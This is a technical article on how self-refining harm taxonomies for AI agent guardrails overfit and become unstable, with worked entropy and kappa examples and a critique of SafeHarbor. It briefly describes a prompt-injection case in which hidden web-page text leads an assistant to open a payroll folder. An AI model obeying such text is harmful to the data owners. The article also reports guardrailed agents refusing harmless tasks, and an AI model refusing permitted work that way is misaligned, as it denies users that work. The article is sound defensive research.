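# Overfitting and instability in safety taxonomies that refine themselves from data

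## What a self-refining safety taxonomy is and the two ways it fails

An AI agent is a language model that can take actions on someone's behalf, such as reading files, sending e-mail, running commands or calling other software. A guardrail is a separate check that allows or blocks the agent's inputs, outputs or actions. Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Guardrail*, describe one that Uber runs for its customer-facing agents. It checks every request before the agent receives it and every reply before the customer does, but it doesn't check the agent's tool calls in between. A guardrail's false-block rate is the share of legitimate cases that it blocks, and its false-allow rate is the share of cases that it should block but lets through. In production, Uber's system keeps the false-block rate below 1% and the false-allow rate below 2%.

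Guardrails use categories because an instruction to stop harmful requests is too vague on its own. A guardrail's safety taxonomy is the set of harm categories it uses. In *AgentDoG* (2026), a framework for diagnosing unsafe agent behaviour, the taxonomy defines which risks the guardrail should identify and how to tell them apart. Pal and colleagues measured how much written categories help, although their categories list permitted requests rather than harms. A model with only a general description of the agent caught 57.3% of out-of-scope messages. With a written list of permitted intents it caught 83.3%, and after one round of rewording it caught 93.5%. The team chose the new wording by reading the model's errors on the same benchmark, so part of the last gain may be specific to that benchmark. They also ran a held-out validation.

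Most taxonomies form a tree, with broad harms at the top and narrow ones below. A category with no subcategories is called a leaf.

### What can change, and who changes it

Meta's Llama Guard, an early guardrail for chatbots, has three parts. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) separates the taxonomy, which has six categories such as "Guns & Illegal Weapons", from the guidelines that define what is acceptable within each category. Both are plain text in the model's prompt. The third part is the classifier's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The team trained the classifier on three quarters of 13,997 labelled prompts and responses and kept the rest for evaluation. An operator can replace the categories without changing the weights.

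The category tree, the written rule for each category and the classifier's weights can each change while the other two stay fixed, and it matters which one changes. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial guardrail at the security company Sangfor that gets new weights in every round. Some rounds address a known harm in a new form, such as a forbidden request in classical Chinese, and their training examples still come from a fixed set of ten harm categories. Other rounds address a harm the guardrail had never covered, such as help with gambling, which it could not learn from more training on the old categories.

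Published systems range from fixed to largely self-refining. Llama Guard is fixed as shipped. Sangfor's guardrail retrains itself, but staff confirm each new threat before a round of retraining begins. Uber's system refines itself further. An automatic proposer groups past errors and drafts changes to the written categories, mostly without retraining, and a person must approve each revision before it goes live.

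In the most automated systems, nobody approves the changes. *Lattice* (Broadhurst, Safi and colleagues, 2026) starts from 100 labelled conversations and uses a language model to create, delete, tighten, loosen and cluster the rules; in the paper's experiment, 23 rules became 6. *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Hu and Hooi, 2026) expands the set of labels itself, though the labels name methods of attack rather than harms. An input that fits no label goes to "other", and if the model then gives an unsafe answer, the system writes a new rule and a matching label. *SafeHarbor* (Liu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) grows a whole tree of harms automatically.

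Here, a taxonomy is self-refining when a program revises its categories or rules based on incoming cases, whether or not a human approves the final version. Human approval helps less than one might hope, because a reviewer who checks a draft against the cases that prompted it will usually find that it fits them.

### A running example

In a fictional example, a company's office assistant has a guardrail with a leaf called "sending data outside the organisation". Reviewers have confirmed the right verdict for 120 cases in that leaf. The guardrail should have blocked 60, such as a customer list going to a private address, and allowed the other 60, such as an invoice going to the customer who owes the money.

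The team wants to split the leaf into narrower categories. The reverse operation, a merge, joins two existing categories into one. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) aligned the overlapping categories of nine safety datasets into 19, then merged those that often occurred together, such as hate speech and discrimination, to end with 15. Either operation produces a new revision, which is a numbered version of the taxonomy with its definitions and rules.

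The 120 requests could be split by channel (e-mail, sharing link or code repository) or by whether they mention a backup. Thirty mention one, and all thirty came from a single attacker who disguised each theft as a backup job.

Decision-tree learning, the branch of machine learning that builds classifiers out of successive questions, has a standard way to score such proposals. Entropy measures in bits how mixed a set of cases is. If a share p₁ of the cases has one label, p₂ another and so on, then

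H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …).

A set with only one label has an entropy of 0 bits, and an even mix of two labels has an entropy of 1 bit, so the undivided leaf, with 60 cases of each label, has an entropy of 1 bit. Information gain measures how much a split reduces the entropy of the labels. It is the entropy before the split minus the average entropy of the new leaves, with each leaf weighted by its number of cases.

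| Split | New leaf | Cases | To block | To allow | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By channel | E-mail | 60 | 18 | 42 | 0.88 |
| | Sharing link | 40 | 24 | 16 | 0.97 |
| | Code repository | 20 | 18 | 2 | 0.47 |
| By backup | Mentions a backup | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| | Does not | 90 | 30 | 60 | 0.92 |

For the channel split, the weighted average is (60 × 0.88 + 40 × 0.97 + 20 × 0.47) / 120, or 0.84 bits, and the gain is 0.16. For the backup split, the average is (30 × 0 + 90 × 0.92) / 120, or 0.69, and the gain is 0.31. Splitting on the attacker's wording therefore yields almost twice the gain of splitting on the channel.

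### Overfitting

Overfitting means drawing distinctions that hold in the cases seen but fail on new ones. Suppose the campaign ends and another 120 cases arrive, again 60 to block and 60 to allow. Twenty mention a backup; ten of those are thefts and ten are legitimate work by the IT department. Both leaves are now an even mix, so the gain of the backup split is zero. A guardrail that followed the majority verdict of each leaf would have been right on 90 of the old cases but is right on only 60 of the new ones, the same as expected from random guessing.

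Ruan, Li and colleagues (2026) encountered a closely related problem in *Beyond Handcrafted Security*. Their system has a language model rewrite an agent's defences after each batch of failures. They instruct the model to treat a rule as overfit if it "only fires on the exact scenario", such as a rule about the phrase "format the backup drive", and to restate it in terms of the abuse behind it. They also forbid any blocking pattern that matches the benchmark's own working folders, because harmless tasks use the same folders.

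The size of the effect depends on which conversations are used for testing. Broadhurst and colleagues report an F1 score, which combines the share of flagged conversations that are harmful with the share of harmful conversations caught. The score was 93% on the cases that shaped the rules and 91% on 652 new conversations from the same domain, a gap they attribute to some overfitting. On conversations about ethics rather than social matters, the starting score was 86%. That larger drop reflects both overfitting and the change of subject, which are hard to separate using the score alone.

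The problem is worse when there is little evidence. In *LiSA*, Kim, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) describe a guardrail that learns written rules from the mistakes users report. They observe that a rule confirmed once can have the same perfect record as a rule confirmed many times.

### Instability

Instability means that small changes in the data, or in their order, produce large changes in the taxonomy. Bertsimas and Digalakis (2023), in *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models*, attribute it to the existence of many models with similar predictive power but quite different structures, so a slight change in the data can change which model is chosen.

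Setting aside the backup split, the office assistant's requests could be split by recipient almost as well as by channel. The guardrail should block 19 of the 65 requests to addresses the company already knows and 41 of the 55 to unknown addresses. Splitting by recipient therefore gains 0.153 bits, slightly less than the 0.158 from splitting by channel, so the taxonomy uses channel. Suppose a reviewer then changes the verdict on one case, a file sent to a known partner by sharing link, from block to allow. The channel split's gain falls to 0.153 bits and the recipient split's rises to 0.164. The taxonomy now splits by recipient, which replaces three leaves with two and gives all 120 cases a new category.

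The order in which reports arrive can cause the same damage. If rules only accumulate, they come to overlap, and the result depends increasingly on which report arrived first. Kim and colleagues therefore rebuild their rules from all stored reports at each refresh.

Instability is often a symptom of overfitting, but a stable taxonomy can still be wrong. *Optimal Survival Trees* (2020), a study of trees that predict the time until an event such as death, describes widely varying trees as a frequent sign of poor performance on unseen data. It also notes that a tree with a single question may pick the same question on every reshuffle of the data and still be wrong, if the data require three levels of questions. The backup split is also wrong but stable, because its lead is so wide that no change to a single verdict could displace it.

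A taxonomy can also be unstable without losing accuracy. According to *Boosted decision trees* (2022), a review written for physicists, a small change in the training sample can yield a drastically different tree, yet with enough data the different trees perform equally well. In the original 120 cases, grouping by channel and giving each group its majority verdict is right 84 times, and doing the same by recipient is right 87 times. If a guardrail switched between the two groupings every month, its accuracy would barely show it.

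Bertsimas and Digalakis distinguish semantic stability, how far two trees make the same predictions, from structural stability, how far they have the same shape. For a guardrail, the nearest everyday measure is churn, the share of cases whose category or verdict changes between two revisions. Changes in category and changes in verdict should be counted separately. The number of rules is a poor substitute for churn. In *AIR* (2026), an agent system that writes guardrail rules after incidents, the number of rules grew in the second round of tests and stayed the same in the third. That is encouraging, but the system can also refine existing rules without changing their number.

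### What the faults cost

An overfit category causes harm by producing wrong verdicts. In the fresh cases above, the backup split lets 50 of 60 thefts through and stops ten legitimate jobs. Kim and colleagues note that when an agent holds real permissions, such errors leak secrets, authorise unsafe actions or block legitimate work.

Instability can make records impossible to compare even when the verdicts barely change. If March's report counts leaks by channel and April's counts them by recipient, nobody can tell whether leaks through sharing links increased. Someone must also relabel the old test cases before using them to compare the two revisions. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) addresses a similar problem in using one guardrail across many settings. A separate taxonomy for each setting would split training and evaluation into incompatible tasks, so it keeps the upper dimensions fixed and varies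 only the leaves. A taxonomy that changes completely every month creates the same incompatibility between months.

### How far the comparison with decision trees holds

A harm taxonomy and a decision tree both divide a mixed collection into narrower groups and attach a verdict to each. They are similar enough to make tree learning worth borrowing from, since it has established methods for splitting groups as cases arrive, for pruning (removing splits whose benefit doesn't justify their complexity) and for handling concept drift (a change over time in the cases or in their right labels). The gains calculated above are exact given the 120 verdicts and the two ways of sorting them, but the trouble lies in those inputs.

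A decision tree chooses among attributes from a list fixed beforehand. In the setting of Bertsimas and Digalakis, each question tests whether a number is below a threshold or whether an item belongs to a listed group. A guardrail's candidate distinctions, by contrast, often come from a language model that has just read the cases, or from clustering, which groups texts by similarity. Because a language model can use any English phrase, it can nearly always find one that separates last month's blocked requests from last month's allowed ones. Guarantees that assume a fixed list of candidates do not cover this kind of search. Liu and colleagues use the entropy formula above but apply it to similarities between texts instead of labels, so their "information gain" is a different quantity despite the name.

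Tree learning also assumes the labels are known, but safety labels are disputed. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) give three reasons: annotators misunderstand the task, the policy is ambiguous, or people hold different values. When they had five language models label chatbot answers about drugs and weapons, each pair disagreed on 10–20% of the samples. At 10%, 12 of the office assistant's 120 verdicts would be disputable, and a single one was enough to reorganise the leaf.

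Category labels are even less reliable than verdicts. In *ATBench*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) audited 1,000 records of agents at work and changed 165 category labels but only 5 safe-or-unsafe verdicts. The auditors could see the existing labels, which probably kept both numbers down. When three annotators independently labelled 50 unsafe records, they matched the final label for how the agent had failed only 67.3% of the time on average. A builder who has the choice should therefore compute information gain on verdicts, as in the example, rather than on category labels.

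Two further mismatches are structural. Every case in a decision tree lands in exactly one leaf, whereas harm categories overlap. Li and colleagues observe that this happens particularly in flat lists that mix causes with consequences. The standard theory also treats cases as independent draws, so the attacker's thirty backup requests count as thirty in the formula, though they are much closer to one independent case.

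## A published case: how SafeHarbor grows its tree of harms

Liu and colleagues presented SafeHarbor at ICML 2026, one of the main machine-learning conferences. They published the exact rule for adding a leaf to its tree of harms, so a reader can test the rule by hand. They also tested how well the finished tree separates harmful from harmless requests.

### The tree and its paired rules

The broad categories at the top of SafeHarbor's tree only guide the search. Each leaf covers a narrow attack pattern and has two written rules: a prohibition describing what to block and an exemption describing similar work to allow.

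One of SafeHarbor's published examples resembles the office assistant's backup problem. An administrator asks an agent to check a remote-login settings file and run a backup script. SafeHarbor retrieves its rules on privacy invasion, which prohibit reading or copying private files without consent but exempt "making a backup copy of a work document", and the guardrail lets the request through. That verdict is right, but an exemption can overfit as easily as a prohibition, and this one could also have let through the thirty thefts that the attacker disguised as backup jobs.

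Exemptions are still useful. Liu and colleagues tested an agent running on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. With the full system, the agent refused 89.2% of harmful tasks and 9.1% of harmless ones. Without exemptions, it refused 94.3% and 25.0%. The refusal rate on harmless tasks is close to a false-block rate, but it also counts refusals by the agent's own model. That makes no difference here because the undefended Qwen model refused none of the harmless tasks.

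A small neural network first scores how harmful each request looks. If the score is low and the request closely resembles a known harmless one, it passes at once. For any other request, SafeHarbor finds the most similar categories, takes the best-matching leaf from each, and gives those leaves' rules to a language model for a final decision. The model's instructions describe the user as an authorised administrator and tell it to favour helpfulness in ambiguous cases, so the exemption may not be the only reason the backup request passed.

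### From a new case to a change in the tree

SafeHarbor grows the tree one harmful trajectory at a time. A harmful trajectory is a record of an agent's steps in response to a harmful request. An encoder turns each trajectory into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated.

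A broad category together with its leaves forms a cluster, and each cluster has a centroid, the average of its members' embeddings. SafeHarbor finds the cluster whose centroid is most similar to the new case. It also retrieves the three harmless trajectories closest to the case, and a language model drafts a prohibition and an exemption from all four. What happens next depends on two thresholds:

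1. If the similarity to the nearest centroid is below 0.5, the case starts a new cluster with the drafted rules.
2. If the similarity is at least 0.5 and a score called information gain is above 0.7, the case becomes a new leaf in the nearest cluster.
3. Otherwise, the language model rewrites the rules of the most similar existing leaf to take account of the case.

Suppose the office assistant's tree has a cluster of data thefts, and someone asks the agent to publish the payroll file through an open sharing link. If the request's similarity to that cluster were 0.4, it would start a new cluster. At 0.8, it would add a new leaf to the existing cluster or change the wording of a leaf already there, depending on its information gain.

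The rewriting step instructs the model to keep the most general prohibition available and to combine the exemptions so that they cover every harmless scenario. The prohibition and the exemptions can therefore both widen with each rewrite, and no later step instructs the model to narrow them.

Liu and colleagues describe "dynamic node splitting and merging" in their abstract, but the printed algorithm does neither in the usual sense. It adds new leaves without dividing existing ones, and it rewrites the text of one leaf at a time without joining any. It also has no step for deleting a leaf, so a leaf created for a passing campaign stays in the tree. *Membrane* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparable memory of safety rules that does allow deletion, as well as creating an entry, updating one or doing nothing.

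Choi and colleagues also point out that SafeHarbor writes its rules offline, whereas their own system learns from the attacks it encounters in use. SafeHarbor built its tree from AgentAlign, a dataset of 4,956 harmful examples and 13,793 benign or neutral ones, and used a language model to generate harder variants of the harmful examples. The published tests therefore cover a tree that grew automatically from prepared data, and don't show how it would develop over months of real traffic.

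### What the splitting rule measures

The score that decides whether a case gets its own leaf begins by giving each member of a cluster a share of a total weight of 1. For a member with embedding zᵢ in a cluster C with centroid c, the share is

pᵢ = exp(Sim(zᵢ, c) / γ) / Σⱼ exp(Sim(zⱼ, c) / γ),

where Sim is similarity and the sum runs over all members. The temperature γ controls how strongly the weights favour members near the centroid. At a low temperature the nearest members take almost everything, while at a high one the shares are nearly equal.

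The entropy of the cluster is H(C) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, and the information gain of a new case z is the change in entropy when z joins:

ΔI = H(C ∪ {z}) − H(C).

The formulas don't match Liu and colleagues' interpretation of a large gain, which they take as a sign that the case is far from the centroid and that the current rules don't cover it.

Hold the centroid fixed and let q be the newcomer's share of the weight. Every existing member's share then shrinks by the factor 1 − q, and the new entropy is h(q) + (1 − q)H(C), where h(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) is the entropy of a two-way division. Subtracting the old entropy leaves

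ΔI = h(q) − qH(C).

This is largest when q = 1/(1 + 2^H(C)), where it equals log₂(1 + 2^−H(C)). However unusual the newcomer is, the gain therefore can't exceed a limit that depends only on the entropy of the existing cluster.

Under the printed rule, a two-member cluster cannot gain another leaf. Its two members are equally similar to their own average, so they have equal shares and an entropy of 1 bit. The ceiling on the entropy gain is then log₂ 1.5, or 0.585 bits, which is below the threshold of 0.7. Recomputing the centroid after the new member joins makes no difference, because three shares can have at most log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits of entropy. With the centroid held fixed, the gain can exceed 0.7 only if the existing entropy is below 0.68 bits, which means the cluster has a single member or one member that outweighs the rest.

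The rule also ranks newcomers in the wrong order. Take four thefts in the office assistant's tree, each with a similarity of 0.9 to the centroid, and assume a temperature of 0.1. Their entropy is 2 bits. A fifth theft would score as follows:

| Newcomer's similarity to the centroid | Its share of the weight | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20% | 0.32 |
| 0.7 | 3.3% | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 0.03 |

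A theft much like the others scores about ten times as high as one that only just belongs in the cluster. The second theft gets so little weight that adding it hardly changes the distribution. Raising the temperature to 1 brings the top and bottom scores to 0.32 and 0.31 without changing their order. At that temperature, the score depends mostly on how many members the cluster already has.

A cluster with one member behaves just as oddly. With the centroid fixed and a temperature of 0.1, a new item gets its own leaf if its similarity to the centroid is above about 0.86. A less similar item only changes the wording of the existing leaf. If SafeHarbor recomputes the centroid instead, every new item scores exactly 1 bit and gets its own leaf, whether it is a near copy or a new kind of theft.

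These results come from the printed formulas, not from running the software. Liu and colleagues give no value for γ. They report an average gain of about 0.6 among their generated examples, which is above the ceiling for a two-member cluster. Many comparisons may have involved clusters with one dominant member, or the released code may differ from the formulas. Anyone reusing the rule should log the gain, the number of members and the similarity for each decision, and check whether the cases that get new leaves are the unfamiliar ones.

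### Why this is not information gain on labels

SafeHarbor's score uses neither verdicts nor a proposed split, unlike the gain calculated for the office assistant's channel split. In the cluster of four thefts, the verdicts have an entropy of 0 because the guardrail should block all four. Adding a legitimate invoice raises the entropy to 0.72 bits, and a split that separates the invoice from the thefts gains the full 0.72, however similar their wording. SafeHarbor's algorithm puts only harmful cases into its clusters, so their verdict entropy is always 0 and no split could produce a label-based gain. Harmless cases influence the wording of the exemptions but never trigger a new leaf. To use label-based gain, a builder would also have to store confirmed legitimate cases in the leaves.

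Liu and colleagues cite incremental decision trees as their inspiration, including Hoeffding trees, which split only after enough cases have accumulated. But SafeHarbor can add a leaf from a single case.

### Evidence that the tree helps

The strongest evidence for the tree comes from an experiment in which Liu and colleagues flattened it into a plain list of rules and tested the list on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents. The share of harmful tasks refused fell from 89.2% to 48.9%, and the share of harmless tasks refused rose from 9.1% to 37.3%. Both kinds of error increased, so the guardrail got worse at telling harmful tasks from harmless ones, rather than just stricter or more lenient. Liu and colleagues attribute the loss to noisier retrieval. This fits a separate comparison, in which 78.1% of the material returned by a standard similarity search was irrelevant, compared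 with 25.8% for SafeHarbor.

The experiment supports having a hierarchy, but it provides little evidence about whether the entropy rule is a good way to grow one. A fairer test of the rule would compare SafeHarbor's tree with one of similar size made by ordinary clustering, or with categories written by hand. Liu and colleagues report neither comparison.

The SafeHarbor researchers varied both thresholds. A low similarity threshold put different attacks in the same cluster and made retrieval noisier, while a high one broke the tree into fragments. A setting of 0.5 worked best. For information gain they chose 0.7, slightly above the average they had observed, and argued that 0.9 would admit too few changes. They judged these settings mainly by having a language model rate, from 1 to 5, how relevant the retrieved rules were to each request. That rating can improve while wrong verdicts increase,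 so a team tuning its own thresholds should also measure false-block and false-allow rates on held-out cases that were not used to build the tree.

### Whether more examples make it worse

In another experiment, Liu and colleagues added raw attack examples to the memory in stages and tested each stage on AgentHarm, again with Qwen2.5-7B. They switched off the small neural network and the generation of harder variants to isolate the effect of the memory.

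| Examples added | Harmful tasks refused | Harmless tasks refused | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 87.5% | 19.3% | 42.9% |
| 500 | 86.4% | 15.9% | 45.8% |
| 1,000 | 88.6% | 8.0% | 48.5% |
| 1,500 | 89.2% | 14.2% | 44.2% |
| 2,000 | 89.2% | 14.2% | 42.7% |

Performance on harmless tasks improves up to 1,000 examples and then declines. Liu and colleagues say it declines because the extra attacks make the system too cautious. Overfitting could produce this pattern, but the first question is whether the rise from 8.0% to 14.2% could be chance.

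That depends on the number of tasks. In *AgentHarm*, Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024) wrote 110 harmful tasks and a harmless counterpart to each, then produced four wordings of every task. They list 264 items in the public test set, but Choi and colleagues used 176 harmful test prompts and 176 harmless ones. The number here is 176, because each refusal rate in the table matches a whole number of tasks out of 176, whereas no whole number out of 264 rounds to 14.2%.

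The agent refused 14 harmless tasks after 1,000 examples and 25 after both 1,500 and 2,000. If the two sets of results were independent samples, this rise of 6.25 percentage points would have a standard error of about 3.3 points. A gap at least that large, about 1.9 standard errors, would appear by chance roughly 6% of the time. The earlier fall, from 34 refusals to 14, is about 3.1 standard errors.

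Two features of the benchmark complicate this calculation. First, the agent faced the same tasks at every stage, so a task-by-task comparison could give stronger evidence of a late rise. If all 14 tasks refused at 1,000 examples were among the 25 refused later, then 11 tasks changed to refusals and none changed back. Second, the tasks are not independent, which weakens the evidence. According to *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026), the 176 tasks consist of 44 scenarios, each worded in four ways. If the four wordings always received the same verdict, the effective sample would be 44 and the late rise would shrink to about 0.9 standard errors.

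The 8.0% figure is also subject to a selection effect, because it is the lowest of five and the best of several noisy results tends to look better than it really is. The late rise is a warning worth following up, but it is too weak to establish that growth should stop at 1,000 examples. With the second thousand examples, the system refused one more harmful request and eleven more harmless ones, which is a poor tradeoff if the result holds up.

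Liu and colleagues also present the experiment as support for their self-refining mechanism, but it can't support the mechanism because the mechanism was active at every stage. They would need to add the same examples to a memory with a fixed set of leaves and compare the results.

### Results on other agents

SafeHarbor hurts performance on harmless tasks much more in some models than in others. In tests by Liu and colleagues, it increased GPT-5's refusals of harmful tasks from 69.3% to 84.9%, while the model's score on harmless tasks fell only from 69.4% to 68.1%. With Qwen3-32B, refusals of harmful tasks rose from 40.8% to 94.3%, but the score on harmless tasks dropped from 82.1% to 65.7%.

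In an outside test, *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) ran SafeHarbor's released version with the newer model DeepSeek-V4-Flash and found a larger loss on harmless tasks. On AgentHarm, the harm score, which gives partial credit for completing harmful tasks, fell from 42.6% to 1.6%, and the score on harmless tasks fell from 67.3% to 41.8%. Success at legitimate work fell from 87.1% to 39.4% for an agent that manages customer records, but did not change on AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday agent tasks.

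Le and colleagues were comparing SafeHarbor with their own competing guardrail, so they had less reason to tune it carefully. Still, the results for Qwen3-32B support the same conclusion. Performance holds on one set of tasks and collapses on another, perhaps because the rules fit the original examples too closely. The threshold might also not suit the new agent, or the customer-record tasks might resemble AgentAlign's harmful examples more than its harmless ones. Inspecting the rules retrieved for the blocked tasks would help distinguish these explanations.

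None of these tests measures instability. Liu and colleagues do not report rebuilding the tree from the same examples, whether in the same order or a different one. Order could matter because each case changes the centroids or rules applied to the next. They set the language model to choose its most likely output every time, which removes one source of variation, but they also let rule generation and later revisions run in parallel, so two builds could process the same cases in different orders. A basic check would be to build the tree several times from shuffled copies of the data, run the same requests through each version, and count how many verdicts differ.

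## Decide which levels may change and how fine categories may get

A team has to decide which parts of the taxonomy a program may change before it asks whether the office assistant's leaf is worth splitting. Some published guardrails keep the upper levels fixed and let only the leaves vary. Others train a classifier to read the policy supplied with each request, and a few let the whole tree grow.

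### What each design holds fixed

*AgentDoG 1.5* keeps its three upper dimensions fixed: where the risk came from, how the agent failed, and what harm followed. Below them, it allows two kinds of change. It adds a leaf when a new setting brings a risk that no existing leaf describes. One example is approval bypass in OpenClaw, an agent that keeps state between sessions and needs permission for some actions. It also makes inherited leaves more specific without renaming them. For the coding agent Codex, for example, "Failure to validate tool outputs" covers test results and build logs.

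This design limits the damage from a badly chosen leaf, because the totals above it stay comparable from month to month, but somebody has to get the upper levels right in advance. *AgentDoG 1.5* used new leaves chosen by its developers, so its results are weak evidence of how well a program would choose them.

Nandwana, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models*, argue for supplying the policy at run time. Their guardrail, built for the games platform Roblox, takes the taxonomy as part of its instructions because content about dating, for example, may suit a product for adults but not one for children. *SingGuard* (2026), from Ant Group, describes a model that checks content against the active rules one by one, marks each rule as hit, not hit or not applicable, and names the rule behind any block. An operator can reword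 a rule without retraining the model.

How well such models follow a changed rule depends on the kind of change. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), from Alibaba, reports two tests. When the testers added new rules for an online shop, the model caught 84% of violations, and 99% of its blocks were right. When they widened or narrowed existing categories, it caught 89% of violations, but only 65% of its blocks were right. No other model in the second test did better than 64%.

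This is probably because the model learned its built-in categories in training and retains the old meaning when the prompt supplies a new one. That is a problem for a self-refining taxonomy, since many of its updates narrow or split existing categories. Giving a changed category a new name and a complete definition might work better than amending the old definition, though *YuFeng-XGuard* doesn't test this.

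Two other results suggest caution. *SingGuard* reports only 74% accuracy when the rules change, up from 65% for the model it started from. And when Nandwana and colleagues left out the training examples that they had generated with language models, largely from Roblox's own policy, their model's F1 score on Roblox's categories fell from 79.6% to 20.3%. Much of the model's adaptation to those categories had therefore happened in training. Gaps in the rules are also a risk, because *SingGuard* allows content that no active rule covers to count as safe, so an operator who forgets a rule leaves that content unblocked.

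If the whole tree can grow, as in SafeHarbor, nobody needs to foresee the next broad kind of harm. But the upper categories can then change too, which changes every comparison that depends on them.

A team can have the classifier read the policy at run time and also fix the upper levels, because how the classifier gets the policy doesn't determine how the policy changes. This combination looks like the best default. People own the upper levels, a program proposes leaves, and the classifier reads the current wording. Cases that fit nowhere wait in an "other" category until a person decides whether they need a new branch. This recommendation is a judgement, since none of these papers tests the combination against free growth.

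### Give each level one question to answer

Keeping the upper levels fixed helps only if they are well made, and a common fault is to mix different kinds of category in one list. For example, *AgentDoG* describes taxonomies that list prompt injection and unauthorised access side by side. Prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text that the agent will read, is a source of risk, while unauthorised access is something that happens later.

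Suppose a web page contains hidden text telling the office assistant to open the payroll folder, and the assistant obeys. Prompt injection and unauthorised access are both correct labels. If a reviewer may choose only one, the choice depends on habit or on which category comes first in the list. If 40 such cases arrive every month, and one reviewer files them all under prompt injection in March while a colleague files them all under unauthorised access in April, the monthly report will show one threat disappearing and another surging, even though the attacks haven't changed.

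A program that revises the taxonomy from those labels will make things worse. It may propose a new leaf for the April surge. If it merges categories that often occur together, it may merge these two, because one causes the other.

*AgentDoG* addresses this by asking separate questions, so the payroll case gets one label for its source, another for the agent's failure and a third for the harm. Li and colleagues add tie-breaking rules in ATBench: the source is the earliest factor that made the situation unsafe, the failure is the dominant unsafe behaviour, and the harm is the main consequence. They accept that one label per question can miss a second valid reading.

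Even careful authors find it hard to keep the levels separate. The introduction to *AgentDoG* calls unauthorised access a consequence, but the next section calls it a behaviour. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), a security taxonomy with 185 narrow variants, aims to separate attack techniques from attack objectives. Yet its domains for user requests include one of techniques (prompt injection and jailbreaks) and four of objectives, such as stealing sensitive information. An injected instruction that asks for a password therefore belongs in two domains.

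The same check would have caught a problem in the office assistant's tree. The leaves for e-mail, sharing links and code repositories are all defined by how the data gets out. A new leaf beside them called "theft disguised as a backup" would be defined by how the theft is hidden. A reviewer can reject that proposal without any statistics, because a disguised theft by e-mail would fit two leaves.

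### Test whether people and models can apply the leaves

The practical limit on how fine a taxonomy can get is whether people and models can tell the categories apart. Computing requirements put almost no limit on it. *SingGuard-NSFA* describes a guardrail that adds a small classifier for each new risk on top of a frozen language model, and going from 5 of these classifiers to 50,000 added 9 milliseconds per check.

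To test whether people can apply a proposed category consistently, two reviewers should sort the same cases without seeing each other's answers or any existing label. The cases should not include those that prompted the proposal. The percentage of cases on which the reviewers agree can be misleading, since two people who both put nearly everything in the same category will often agree by chance.

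Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected from two people guessing at their own usual rates, then

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. Suppose the office assistant's team wants to divide the 60 cases that the guardrail should have blocked into deliberate theft and careless sharing. Two reviewers sort them as follows:

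| | Reviewer B: deliberate | Reviewer B: careless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A: deliberate | 42 | 6 | 48 |
| Reviewer A: careless | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Total | 48 | 12 | 60 |

The two reviewers agree on 48 of the 60 cases, or 80%. But each reviewer calls 80% of cases deliberate, so they would agree by chance on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.375. If the two leaves had been equally common, the same twelve disagreements would have given a kappa of 0.6.

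The lower figure reflects a real weakness, because both reviewers chose "careless" for only 6 of the 18 cases that at least one of them labeled that way. A rule for careless sharing would apply to different cases depending on who reviewed them. Because kappa depends on how common each category is, a team should keep the full table as well as the score.

Published agreement figures for agent safety are mostly raw percentages. In the table below, the human scores show average agreement with the final label in the ATBench study of 50 unsafe records. The *AgentDoG* score comes from an earlier version of ATBench with 500 records, and the other two model scores come from the current version with 1,000. GPT-5.4 is a general-purpose OpenAI model.

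| Judgement | Options | People | *AgentDoG* (4B) | *AgentDoG 1.5* (4B) | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe or unsafe | 2 | – | 92.8% | 72.4% | 73.7% |
| Risk source | 8 | 84.7% | 82.0% | 75.2% | 33.6% |
| Failure mode | 14 | 67.3% | 32.4% | 27.5% | 13.5% |
| Real-world harm | 10 | 84.7% | 58.4% | 62.9% | 30.2% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the verdict has two options and covers all the records, while the other judgements have more options and cover only the unsafe records. Still, the number of options can't explain the pattern. The newer *AgentDoG 1.5* model was slightly more accurate at choosing among eight risk sources than at choosing between safe and unsafe, and far less accurate on failure modes. People also found failure modes hardest. If the leaves within each dimension are about equally common, the human scores corrected for chance are roughly 0.83 for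 source and harm and 0.65 for failure mode.

The high score on risk source may overstate a trained model's ability. The same kind of program generated the training and test records and inserted each risk in a chosen place, so the model may have learned to recognize signs of the insertion.

Li and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty with failure modes to categories with similar meanings. In one of their examples, four models all correctly labelled a record as unsafe, but none identified the failure as choosing a malicious tool. They chose broader categories such as "unconfirmed or over-privileged action" instead. GPT-5.4 identified the failure in 16.7% of all records where a malicious tool was chosen. It identified the source of explicit malicious user requests much more often, 73.8% of the time.

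An average kappa over a whole taxonomy can hide one boundary on which annotators agree poorly, so a team should compute kappa for the two leaves it proposes to create. The ATBench agreement study can't supply that figure because its 50 records are spread over 14 failure modes, which leaves three or four for each.

A distinction that people can draw may still be too hard for the guardrail, so models need their own test. Asking several models is an easy way to find the disputed cases. *AgentDoG* used four models to judge each of the 500 earlier records, and all four agreed on only 273. People then checked a random fifth of those 273 and confirmed every one, while pairs of reviewers examined all of the other 227. Agreement among all four models seems a fair sign that a verdict is easy, although about 55 checks without an error can't rule out an error rate of up to 5%.

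### How disagreement limits splitting

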